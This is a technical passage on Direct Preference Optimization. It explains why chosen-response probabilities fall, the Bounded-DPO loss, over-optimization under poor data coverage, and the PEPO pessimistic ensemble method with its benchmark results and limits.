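Training dynamics depend on the rejected responses partly because DPO can reduce its loss without making the chosen response more likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss for a single pair approaches its minimum whenever the rejected response's probability approaches zero, almost regardless of the chosen response's probability. The gradient with respect to the rejected probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l)$, so this gradient can dominate as the rejected response becomes less likely.

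Since probabilities sum to one, any probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose between them goes to other responses. Suppose a model gives the chosen response 10%, the rejected one 60%, and all others 30%. A training step multiplies the chosen response's weight by $e$, divides the rejected one's by $e$, and leaves the others unchanged. After rescaling, the probabilities are 34%, 28% and 38%. The other responses gain 8 percentage points even though no labeller has compared them with anything.

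Cho and colleagues observed this in a toy task with four prompts and four responses each, where DPO failed to suppress some of the responses missing from the data. They also trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Chosen and rejected responses both became less probable, the rejected ones faster, so their combined probability also fell. Training for so many passes on so little data exaggerates the effect.

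Another explanation for the falling probability of chosen responses doesn't depend on the shape of the loss. Kim and colleagues found that a training step on a single pair worked as intended and also raised the probability of a response similar to the chosen one, but a step on a whole batch lowered the probability of many chosen responses. They attribute this to similarities between responses, since lowering the probability of a rejected response can also lower that of a chosen response that resembles it. If so, rejected responses that closely resemble chosen ones are risky even when correctly labeled.

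Won and colleagues argue that a fall in the probability of chosen responses can be useful. If the reference policy concentrates on a few answers and labellers prefer a wider variety, training has to take probability away from the common ones. They tested this with a version of DPO that prevents chosen responses from becoming less likely. On Magpie-G27, a second instruction dataset, the restricted version had a win rate of 24.0% on the Arena-Hard benchmark, while ordinary DPO scored between 25.4% and 30.0% depending on $\beta$. The restricted version did better on questions that test knowledge. A fall is therefore a reason to check what the model now writes, but it doesn't prove that training has failed.

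Cho and colleagues' remedy, Bounded-DPO, changes the loss and leaves the data alone. It replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture,

$$\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x),$$

where $\lambda$ is now a weight between 0 and 1. The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, so pushing the rejected response towards zero soon stops helping. For a single pair, as long as every step lowers the loss, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. With $\lambda=0.5$, the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 25.3 with DPO to 27.2 for the small Qwen model, and from 72.7 to 74.3 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from one run. The new loss also has a different minimum from DPO's, so a builder who uses it gives up DPO's guarantee of recovering the reward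 under the Bradley–Terry model.

### High-reward responses missing from the data

If no comparison includes an excellent response, the data can't identify its reward, because any score for it fits them equally well. Pan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both present theorems that a DPO step leaves the probability of such a response unchanged. Taken literally, this is too strong, since the probabilities of missing responses change whenever the others do, as in the example where 30% became 38%. But nothing in the data justifies that change. Kim and colleagues also prove that a policy can minimise the DPO loss whatever probabilities it assigns to responses outside the dataset.

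Longer training may then lead to *over-optimization*, in which the loss keeps improving while the model's answers get worse. The policy has moved towards responses that its learned reward overrates, and the dataset has too few comparisons to correct the error.

Theorists measure this risk by how well the data cover a policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use the coefficient

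$$C(\pi)=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)},$$

averaged over prompts, where $\mu$ is the base distribution. If a policy always gives a response that makes up 20% of the candidates, its coefficient is 5. If it always gives a response that makes up 0.1% of them, the coefficient is 1,000. Guarantees for DPO depend on the worst coefficient of any policy, because DPO might mistakenly favour the rare response. A cautious method needs good coverage only of the policy it hopes to match.

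Earlier cautious versions of DPO required developers to know the distribution that produced the data, or a policy close to it. Developers using UltraFeedback don't know this distribution, because the candidate responses came from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available. Barla and colleagues avoid the requirement with pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO). They split the dataset into separate parts and train a small DPO adapter on each, with a slightly more conservative loss. For each response, they take the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies gives it, after correcting for each policy's overall level on the prompt.

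Suppose one of two possible answers is well covered by the data and the other is barely covered. Three policies give the barely covered answer probabilities of 60%, 5% and 10%, and give the rest to the well-covered one. Without the correction, the lowest probabilities are 5% for the barely covered answer and 40% for the other. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they become 11% and 89%, whereas averaging the three policies would give the barely covered answer 25%. To sample from the combined policy, PEPO draws an answer from one of the three policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of them gives that answer, divided by the probability given by the policy it was drawn from. When the policies disagree strongly, PEPO rejects most draws and takes longer to answer. A faster version combines the policies token by token.

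Barla and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback and measured how often each beat its starting point on AlpacaEval. With DPO, the win rate rose during the first few passes over the data and then dropped, and stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best version. With the token-by-token version of PEPO, the win rate rose and levelled off. At each method's best stage, PEPO reached 76.1% with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the stronger of two earlier cautious methods.

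The guarantee doesn't extend to these experiments. It covers only a finite set of prompts and responses whose probabilities can all vary independently. It also requires more policies as the number of responses grows, and an amount of data that grows with the square of that number. For $10^{60}$ possible responses, it would require nearly 1,000 policies, whereas two or three were enough to stabilise training in practice. Barla and colleagues consider it an open problem to prove a similar guarantee for general models when the data distribution is unknown.

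PEPO also relies on disagreement between policies that start from the same reference model. If no part of the dataset contains a certain kind of response, the policies may all extrapolate in the same way and agree on a wrong probability. If the missing response is excellent, caution keeps the model from favouring it but provides no evidence that it is good. To learn its reward, the developer has to generate similar responses and ask labellers to compare them with the others.
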